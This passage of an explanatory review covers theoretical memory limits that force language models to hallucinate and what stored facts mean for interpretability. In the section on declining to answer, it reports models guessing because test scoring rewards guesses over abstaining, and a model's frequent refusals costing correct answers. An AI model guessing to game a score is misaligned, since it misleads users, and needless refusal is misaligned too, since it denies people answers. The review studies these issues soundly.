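Errors rose with the number of facts and fell as the rank increased, as the theory predicts. The pattern was the same at rank 16 in three other models, including a mixture of experts. In one of them, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, errors also depended on how the questions were worded. With 8,192 facts, the model got 33 percent of direct questions wrong, 57 percent of paraphrased ones, and 63 percent of those that reworded the relation. For names it had never seen, its error rate stayed within about one percentage point of 90 percent, the rate for guessing.

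The adapters may not have run out of memory, however. Based on the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, the rank-4 adapter has about 3.1 million parameters, and 28,672 random digits take only 95,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues stored about 2 bits per parameter in an adapter that, like these, was in the attention layers. At that density, the rank-4 adapter would have had room for more than 60 times as many facts.

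Too little training is a more likely cause. Each fact appeared only 20 times, in two sentences on each of ten passes. A higher rank may help a model learn faster as well as store more. Training the rank-4 adapter for longer would separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no such run. They treat rank as a proxy for memory, not a number of bits, because the choice of layers, the training method and the architecture also affect how much memory an adapter can use. Their experiments confirm that a model can fail on facts it was trained on and that failures increase with the number of facts, but they don't show how close the errors come to the theoretical minimum.

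### Rejecting false claims

A model may also have to judge whether a given claim is true. Guo and Li treat this as membership testing, which means deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set, here the set of known facts. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. They assume that the model saw every true fact in training and that every other claim is false, so missing data can't cause errors.

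Computer scientists have long saved space on this task by accepting a few wrong items. For example, the invented people's birthdates have 67,200 possible values, which a fixed formula could sort into 128 groups of 525. A program would then store only the group that contains each person's true date, which takes 7 bits instead of 16. Because it would accept any date in that group, it would never reject a true birthdate, but it would accept 524 wrong ones per person, or about 1 in 128.

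Guo and Li prove that when true claims are rare, the least memory per fact is

Σ P(x)·log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the share of true claims that get the score x, and Q(x) is the share of false claims that do. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two sets of scores are. In the birthdate example, every true claim scores 1 and so does one false claim in 128, so the sum is log₂ 128, or 7 bits.

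Guo and Li prove that the best strategy for a model short of memory is to give every true claim the same high score, if the error is −ln x for a true claim with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. Giving medium scores to poorly stored claims wastes memory. Under the best strategy, most false claims get zero, but some get exactly the same score as the true ones. No threshold on the score can remove those false claims without also removing all the facts. If a share q of the false claims gets the high score, the memory per fact is log₂(1/q) bits.

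The shared score depends on how the errors are weighted. Guo and Li average the error over true claims and over false claims separately. If both averages count equally, the best shared score in the birthdate example is about 99 percent. If every claim counted equally, it would be about 0.2 percent, because only one in 525 accepted dates is true. The model still couldn't distinguish the true date from the other 524, but it would give them all low scores and could decline to answer. The theorem therefore shows that a model short of memory confuses some false claims with facts, but its confidence in them also depends on the training objective.

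### Accepting fewer facts to reject more falsehoods

Xu and colleagues extend the result to models that miss some of the facts. They measure the information available per fact, R, in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. A model that accepts every fact must also accept at least a fraction e⁻ᴿ of the false claims. At seven bits per fact, or 4.85 nats, that fraction is about 0.8 percent, which is again 1 in 128. If the model uses part of its memory for rules, R includes only what is left for arbitrary facts.

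For a model that accepts only a share α of the facts, the limit becomes

false-acceptance rate ≥ exp(−(R + h(α))/α)

with h(α) also in nats. For the birthdates at 7 bits per fact, this gives:

| True dates accepted | Lowest possible share of false dates accepted | Wrong dates accepted per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 128 | 525 |
| 90% | 1 in 315 | 213 |
| 50% | 1 in 65,536 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 in 2.5 billion | 0.00003 |

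Both papers emphasize that false acceptances cannot disappear if the memory per fact is limited and the model accepts some fixed share of the facts, but the formula implies that they can become extremely rare. A model that accepts only half of the true dates could cut its false acceptances about 500-fold, and one that accepts only a quarter would make hardly any. The proof that the rate never reaches zero assumes an unlimited supply of plausible false claims, but with 67,200 possible dates per person, a little over 16 bits per fact is enough to reject every wrong date.

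### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li looked for the predicted errors in two-layer transformers trained to score strings as true or false. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the false claims were other random strings. The models had about 8,800, 15,100 or 33,100 parameters.

In the score distributions shown for the model with 15,145 parameters, some false strings scored as high as the true ones under every weighting of the two errors. The scores used only about 12 percent more information to separate true from false than the theorem's minimum for the same errors. The models stored close to 2 bits per parameter, and this one had one parameter per string, so it had about 2 bits for each string. With that much memory, the best strategy would give about a quarter of all false strings the same score as the true ones.

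When the researchers put more weight on recalling facts, recall improved but many more false strings got high scores. When they put little weight on recall, the scores of both facts and false strings spread out. The theorem doesn't predict this, and Guo and Li attribute it to the architecture and to the function that produces the score.

The next experiment used adapters trained on Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, with 10,000 facts. The facts were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In 12 runs, the information in the scores was 14 to 22 percent above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't bring the ISBN runs any closer to the limit than the random-number runs.

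These adapters stored only 0.17 bits per parameter at rank 4 and 0.27 at rank 2. Halving the rank reduced the total stored by only about a fifth, which suggests that the number of parameters was not the main constraint. Guo and Li argue more generally that a large model has far less memory for arbitrary facts than its parameter count suggests, because training limits memorization and other patterns take up some of the space. It's therefore unclear how many of a released model's false statements come from a lack of memory.

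### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains false statements without assuming a limit on memory. It studies calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in text like the training data.

Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of them appear only once. The standard Good-Turing estimate is that about 20 percent of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new. A calibrated model must therefore reserve about 20 percent of its probability for birthdays it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so about 20 percent of the birthdays it generates will be false.

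Kalai and Vempala also show that their lower bound on the rate of false statements cannot be made much higher in general. They describe an algorithm that memorizes every fact in its training data, stays calibrated, and still produces false statements at a rate close to the bound, so more memory would not help it.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that unless the probabilities of the facts are suitably regular, the guarantee includes an error term that grows with the size of the training text. This term makes the guarantee empty once the text is too large compared with the number of unseen claims.

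Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can decline to. The version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relates false statements to a sorting task. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

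rate of false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. V/E is small for birthdays because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model can learn to tell valid spellings from false ones because spellings follow patterns, but it can't do the same for birthdays it has never seen. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem.

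This argument concerns models that have only learned to predict text. Developers then train them further to make fewer false statements, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how tests are scored. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while a refusal earns nothing. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

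### Can a model decline instead?

In these accounts, arbitrary facts are especially prone to error because no pattern separates the true claims from the false ones. The accounts differ on whether declining to answer solves the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about the 2025 paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Guo and Li reply that a model needs memory to separate the facts it has stored from other claims. Without enough memory, it either accepts some falsehoods or rejects facts it could have given.

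The papers disagree partly because their assumptions differ. Kalai and Vempala put no limit on memory and ask about facts the model has never seen, whereas Guo and Li limit the memory of a model that has seen every fact. A real model can have both problems. The papers also define calibration differently. Xu and colleagues consider a model whose stated confidence in a claim matches the chance that the claim is true. With enough memory, such a model could in principle accept every fact and no falsehood. This doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala's result, which concerns how often a model generates each statement.

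Both sides also accept that a model makes no false statements if it declines every question. The table for birthdates suggests that an ideal model, at least, can avoid most wrong answers while giving up a moderate number of correct ones, even when memory is short.

Released models provide some evidence that declining to answer can prevent many errors while losing few correct answers. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini gets slightly fewer questions right but makes far fewer errors, because it often declines. However, too much caution can lose many correct answers, as Claude Sonnet 4's frequent refusals in Li's test showed.

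Kalai and colleagues also told four leading models of late 2025 how much credit they would get for declining to answer, and the models declined more often when the credit was higher. But at the settings equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. This means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers they gave were right at the first setting, and fewer than 90 percent at the second. A model may be unable to fully separate what it knows from what it doesn't, which would explain this result, but so would earlier training that rewarded guessing.

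A further test suggests that these models were not at the limit. When each model answered a question twice and declined if its answers disagreed, it gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which could be an ordinary trade-off. But when the models were told to always give a best guess, choosing the better of two answers raised accuracy in all four. Each model must therefore have held usable information that its single answers did not reflect, and better training or checking could recover some of it without adding memory.

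No published experiment settles how much of the remaining error is due to limited memory. A direct test would teach models of several sizes the same set of arbitrary facts, with enough exposures to each, and reward them for declining when unsure. If limited memory is the main cause, larger models should give fewer wrong answers at the same rate of correct ones. Guo and Li's experiment with small transformers comes closest, but their models scored claims as true or false rather than answering questions.

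## What the limit means for explaining a whole model

A written explanation of a model also needs space for the facts the model stores. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer trained networks, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes the usual goal as a circuit, a graph of simple operations whose inputs and outputs have a meaning in the subject. For a network that adds numbers modulo 113, that description could be one line of code. The most ambitious aim is to describe an entire language model in far less space than its parameters need.

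### Why a complete description must contain the facts

A complete description of a model that has learned the million invented biographies would let a reader work out the model's answer to any question, including every birthdate. The description therefore contains the facts, so by the counting proof it needs about 55 million bits, whether it is in English, equations or code.

A better theory of transformers would not lower this number. The same theory would apply to a model trained on a different million people, so it can't contain either group's birthdates.

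The argument assumes that the reader doesn't already have the facts and that the description has to reproduce all the model's answers. It also allows a description much shorter than the model, since a model that stores 2 bits of facts in each 16-bit parameter takes up eight times as many bits as the facts.

### 112 billion bits of parameters and 14 billion bits of facts

The same arithmetic applies to a model with 7 billion parameters, which Allen-Zhu and Li expect to be able to hold 14 billion bits of facts:

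| What is stored | Billions of bits |
|---|---|
| All parameters at 16 bits each | 112 |
| All parameters at 8 bits each | 56 |
| Facts, at 2 bits per parameter | 14 |
| Facts, at 1 bit per parameter, as after 100 exposures | 7 |

No complete description of a model can be shorter than the arbitrary facts the model holds. The 14 billion bits are a capacity, and a particular model may hold much less, which would lower this minimum length.

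The limit does not apply to the other 98 billion bits. A short program may be able to reproduce them, or they may be hard to compress for some unrelated reason. At least half of the 112 billion bits seem dispensable, since rounding each parameter to 8 bits loses almost no facts, and this rounding doesn't require understanding the network. Some of the discarded digits are probably left over from the random values the parameters had before training.

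A model full of facts can have a description shorter than its parameters, but the complete description would still be too long for a textbook. If the model is full, its 14 billion bits are enough to store about 875 million birthdates, which would take almost 28 years to read at one per second, day and night.

### Counting characters on a curve

Interpretability researchers often describe a model's internal activity in terms of features, patterns that become active when the text has a certain property. Software can find features automatically, but it may return millions of them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a set of 10 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call the resulting fragmentation a "complexity tax" on the explanation. The explanation would be less complex if many narrow features turned out to be points on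 a few manifolds.

They found such a case in how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. When the Gettysburg Address is wrapped to 40 characters, the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. Adding a space and "fathers" would make 42, so the line ends there. The model must count the characters in the line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

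Ten features track the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a single twisting curve that describes all 150 values. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in these averages. At any point on the curve, two or three neighboring features are active, and their relative strengths give the position.

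The model also computes with these curves. Certain attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a fixed offset. The match is strongest when a particular number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate of how many remain. When the researchers replaced only the six dimensions of activity that encode the count with their average values for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place.

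This explanation is short because the answers follow a rule. A single comparison gives the same answers as a lookup table with 306,000 entries, one for each combination of 150 counts, 136 line widths and 15 word lengths.

Even here, the model has to store a list of how many characters each token contains, because it receives tokens as numbers, without their spelling. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at about 3 bits per length, the list would take about 150,000 bits. An explanation can leave this list out because anyone with the tokenizer can rebuild it.

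Gurnee and colleagues add that describing a manifold explicitly takes researchers a lot of time. Doing so is straightforward for a known quantity such as a count, but hard for more complex concepts.

### Where the curve stops helping with birthdates

A model might well represent dates along a similar curve. An explanation would then need one curve instead of a separate feature for each of the 67,200 possible birthdates. Specifying the curve by ten points in six dimensions, at 16 bits per coordinate, would take 960 bits.

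The curve describes which birthdates are possible and how they relate to each other, but not which person was born on which date. Placing Anya Forger at her point on the curve still takes 16 bits. For a million people, the assignments take about 16 million bits, nearly 17,000 times the 960 bits used to describe the curve. A more elegant curve would reduce only those 960 bits.

Putting the people on a curve of their own doesn't help either. If the model arranged them in order of birth, a simple rule could match positions on the two curves, but somebody would have to record that order. A complete ordering of a million people takes about 18.5 million bits, more than the birthdates, because it also ranks people who share a birthdate.

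Accepting less precision shortens the explanation only a little. An explanation that placed everyone within five days of the true date would still need about 12.6 bits per person.

The same limit applies to linear maps that decode capitals from a model's representations of countries, since those representations must already contain the pairing.

### An attempt to reverse engineer a lookup

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to work out how a model uses its parameters to look up facts. They studied a single type of fact, the sport an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each of the 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

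They found where the lookup happens. For athletes with two-token names, the first two attention layers combine the first name and surname at the surname's position. Five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons, then produce a representation from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport. A neuron here is one key in a feed-forward layer together with its value. Later attention layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

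They were much less successful in finding out how the five layers do it. To test whether individual neurons recognize a full name and add the sport in a single step, the team measured how much more strongly neurons responded to Michael Jordan than to names such as Keith Jordan or Michael Smith. The neurons that feed the classifier were already receiving a signal specific to the full name, so earlier neurons must have done part of the recognition.

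Another possibility was that the first few layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, like a hash function, and the later layers look up that code. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe could not read the sport from them. But a probe could read the sport more accurately with each layer, which rules out a clean division between scrambling and lookup. A mixture of the two remains possible, and the team found it very hard to confirm or refute.

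After six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues gave up on working out the mechanism. They suggest treating the early layers as something like an embedding table for names that span several tokens, and studying the output of those layers. They count the result as evidence against being able to fully reverse engineer a model, though they don't claim to have shown that it is impossible.

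### Why the lookup had no readable steps

The fourth post in the series, from Google DeepMind, offers an explanation for the failure. It distinguishes properties of a single example, such as being LeBron James, from properties that many examples share, such as having the first name George. If a task is pure memorization, no shared property available beforehand helps predict the answer. In that case, a neuron that responds with strength 3 to LeBron James and 1 to Aaron Judge can't be described more simply than by listing those responses. Each neuron is a small lookup table and the network adds these tables together, so the only complete account of its steps is the table of inputs and outputs.

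Many real tasks combine rules with exceptions. Researchers could hope to find the rule for English plurals inside a network, but they would still have to list exceptions such as "child".

This argument is about readable steps, whereas the counting proof is about length. *Fact Finding* shows that facts can be short to list even when the steps that recall them are hard to read. The sports of 1,500 athletes take at most about 2,400 bits, and a printed list of them would fill a few pages, so length was no obstacle. The team could easily write down what the layers computed for these athletes, but not how 50,000 neurons computed it.

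A lookup can also be readable but very wasteful. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a feed-forward layer can store facts with three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. Each neuron's purpose would be obvious, but with 195 countries and 195 capitals, the construction uses about 114,000 neurons, three times as many as in all of GPT-2 small. A denser form of storage would suit a model with limited memory better.

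### A formula with the list inside

Dense storage need not be mysterious, however. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a formula that builds a fact-storing feed-forward layer without any training:

output = B·((A·x) ⊙ (G·x))

Here x is the question written as a list of numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The grids A and G contain random numbers. The grid B is a sum with one term for each fact, and each term combines the fact's answer with the products that its question generates.

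In effect, the layer compares a new question with every stored question and adds up the stored answers, weighted by similarity. The similarity is roughly the square of how well two questions match. Squaring reduces interference because an accidental match of 0.1 counts for only 0.01. The number of facts the layer can store grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, which is the best possible rate. For the same number of facts, the earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best version of this one.

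A program of a few lines can generate A and G from a seed, but it needs the full list of facts to build B. The formula therefore explains the lookup without compressing the facts.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any trained feed-forward layer is equivalent to a memory of this kind, given a sufficiently varied set of examples and a suitable measure of similarity. This result has limited value for interpretability because the examples are the layer's own inputs and outputs. The theorem therefore also applies to a layer that handles grammar, and it doesn't show which facts, if any, a layer contains.

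The construction does have a practical use in editing facts. In small transformers, Garcia and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer with one built from an edited list of facts. This changed the intended facts almost perfectly and left the others unchanged, whereas earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30 percent when a tenth of the facts had to change.

### Separating memorization by loss curvature

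If facts and reasoning used separate parts of a network, a researcher could explain the reasoning without explaining the facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a separation in OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

Curvature measures how quickly the loss rises when the parameters shift in a given direction. A direction that serves one memorized passage matters a lot for that passage and hardly at all for others. Suppose shifting it raises the loss on one passage in 1,000 by 100 units and leaves the others unchanged. The average increase is only 0.1. A direction used by a shared mechanism might raise the loss on every passage by 1 unit, so its average is ten times higher. When curvature is averaged over many texts, the directions used for memorization are therefore flat, meaning they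 have low curvature. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* explains this in plainer terms.

Merullo and colleagues rewrote grids of parameters in three of the 32 layers as sums of components, ranked by average curvature. They kept the highest-ranked components until these made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and removed the rest. Then they compared the edited model with the original:

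| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation while leaving logical reasoning intact. Predictions of ordinary text got slightly worse, by about a quarter of a bit per token.

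Factual recall was in between. Accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by only a few points, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent. Accuracy tended to fall most on rarer relations, although the frequency ranking came from a related model and measured frequency only indirectly. Common facts may rely on directions that many texts use, or the model may store them in several places.

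The arithmetic results are a reason not to treat the flat directions as the incompressible part of the model. Addition follows a short rule, unlike birthdates, yet the edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model set up every step correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. The original model may have memorized sums, or it may use a precise mechanism that few other tasks need. Curvature measures how widely the model uses a direction, and a rarely used mechanism can still have a short description.

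The edit also doesn't show how much of the model consists of facts, because the 60 percent is a share of curvature, not of bits, and most factual answers survived. Merullo and colleagues add that removed memories may return after further training, so the facts may still be partly present. Their results are better evidence that a model can reason about a supplied text without some of the parameters it uses for recall. They mention that smaller models might be trained to specialize in reasoning.

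### Pointing to an outside list

An explanation can describe how the lookup works and refer the reader to an encyclopedia for the facts. One such explanation is that the model recognizes a name, retrieves a birthdate and writes it out, and that the dates are the ones in Wikidata. This legitimately shortens the description, because the minimum length depends on what the reader already has.

A model may know only some of the facts in an encyclopedia, so an explanation that refers to the encyclopedia must also record which ones. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model holds 1.5 billion of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion triples, at 9 bits each. Listing those values takes 13.5 billion bits. If the known triples are scattered at random, marking which tenth of the database the model knows takes 7 billion bits, about half as many as listing the values.

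The marking would be much shorter if frequency determined what a model knows. But frequency only partly predicts this, so the reader would still need many corrections.

The encyclopedia also gives the true answer when the model gives a false one, so a reader who relies on it can't predict the model's mistakes. Predicting those mistakes may be the main reason for examining the model.

Researchers can instead use the training data to explain a model's answers. Google DeepMind's team suggests doing this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training text contributed to an answer. These might explain why a model gives a false answer, but they don't show how the parameters produce it, and the training text is usually far larger than the model.

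### Accepting the table as understood

On one view, researchers understand a lookup once they know its inputs and outputs, just as they need no deeper explanation of why a telephone directory lists a certain number beside a name. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) treats factual recall as an operation in its own right. In its idealized example, a feed-forward layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the basketball player, and the weights attached to that feature directly supply facts such as the sport he plays.

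This approach doesn't shorten the description, since the table is just as long. It also doesn't let us read the table from the parameters, unless real models resemble the idealized example. Nanda and colleagues couldn't trace the lookup to specific neurons, or even to a single layer.

The more serious problem is that researchers can't easily tell when the table is complete. *Fact Finding* covered 1,500 facts and guesses that the model knows more than 50,000. It acknowledges that researchers who don't understand the mechanism might find it hard to verify that they have found every fact the layers supply. One partial check is to replace the layers with the known table and measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. A small drop would show that the table covers most of what commonly comes up, but the table could still lack a rare entry, such as a response to one particular password.

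### Explaining only what a question requires

Most interpretability research doesn't attempt a complete description of a model. The counting study explains one skill of Claude 3.5 Haiku without mentioning any birthdates. Nanda and colleagues expect most of the computation that matters for practical questions to happen in the middle and later layers, which use the facts earlier layers look up.

The minimum length of an explanation that answers a specific question about a model is the entropy of the facts that bear on that question, which may be close to zero. Such an explanation offers no guarantee about the rest of the model. Researchers can safely leave out a fact only if they have grounds for thinking it makes no difference, and those grounds may be hard to find. For example, an explanation of how a model gives medical advice can describe the general reasoning steps, but whether a particular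 recommendation is dangerous may depend on a single stored dose.

### The unmeasured share of facts

The more of a real model consists of arbitrary facts, the less of it a short explanation could cover, and nobody has measured that share. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models that had little to learn except facts.

Researchers could estimate the minimum amount of arbitrary factual information a model stores by testing it on a random sample from a large database. If a model recalled 5 percent of Wikidata's triples beyond what it could guess or derive, and each contained 9 bits of information, it would hold about 6.8 billion bits of arbitrary facts. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that would be 6 percent of its size at 16-bit precision and 12 percent at 8-bit precision. The true total could be higher, since a model also learns facts that aren't in Wikidata.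 The sample would give an estimated minimum length for a complete description of the model, but it wouldn't show which parameters hold the facts.
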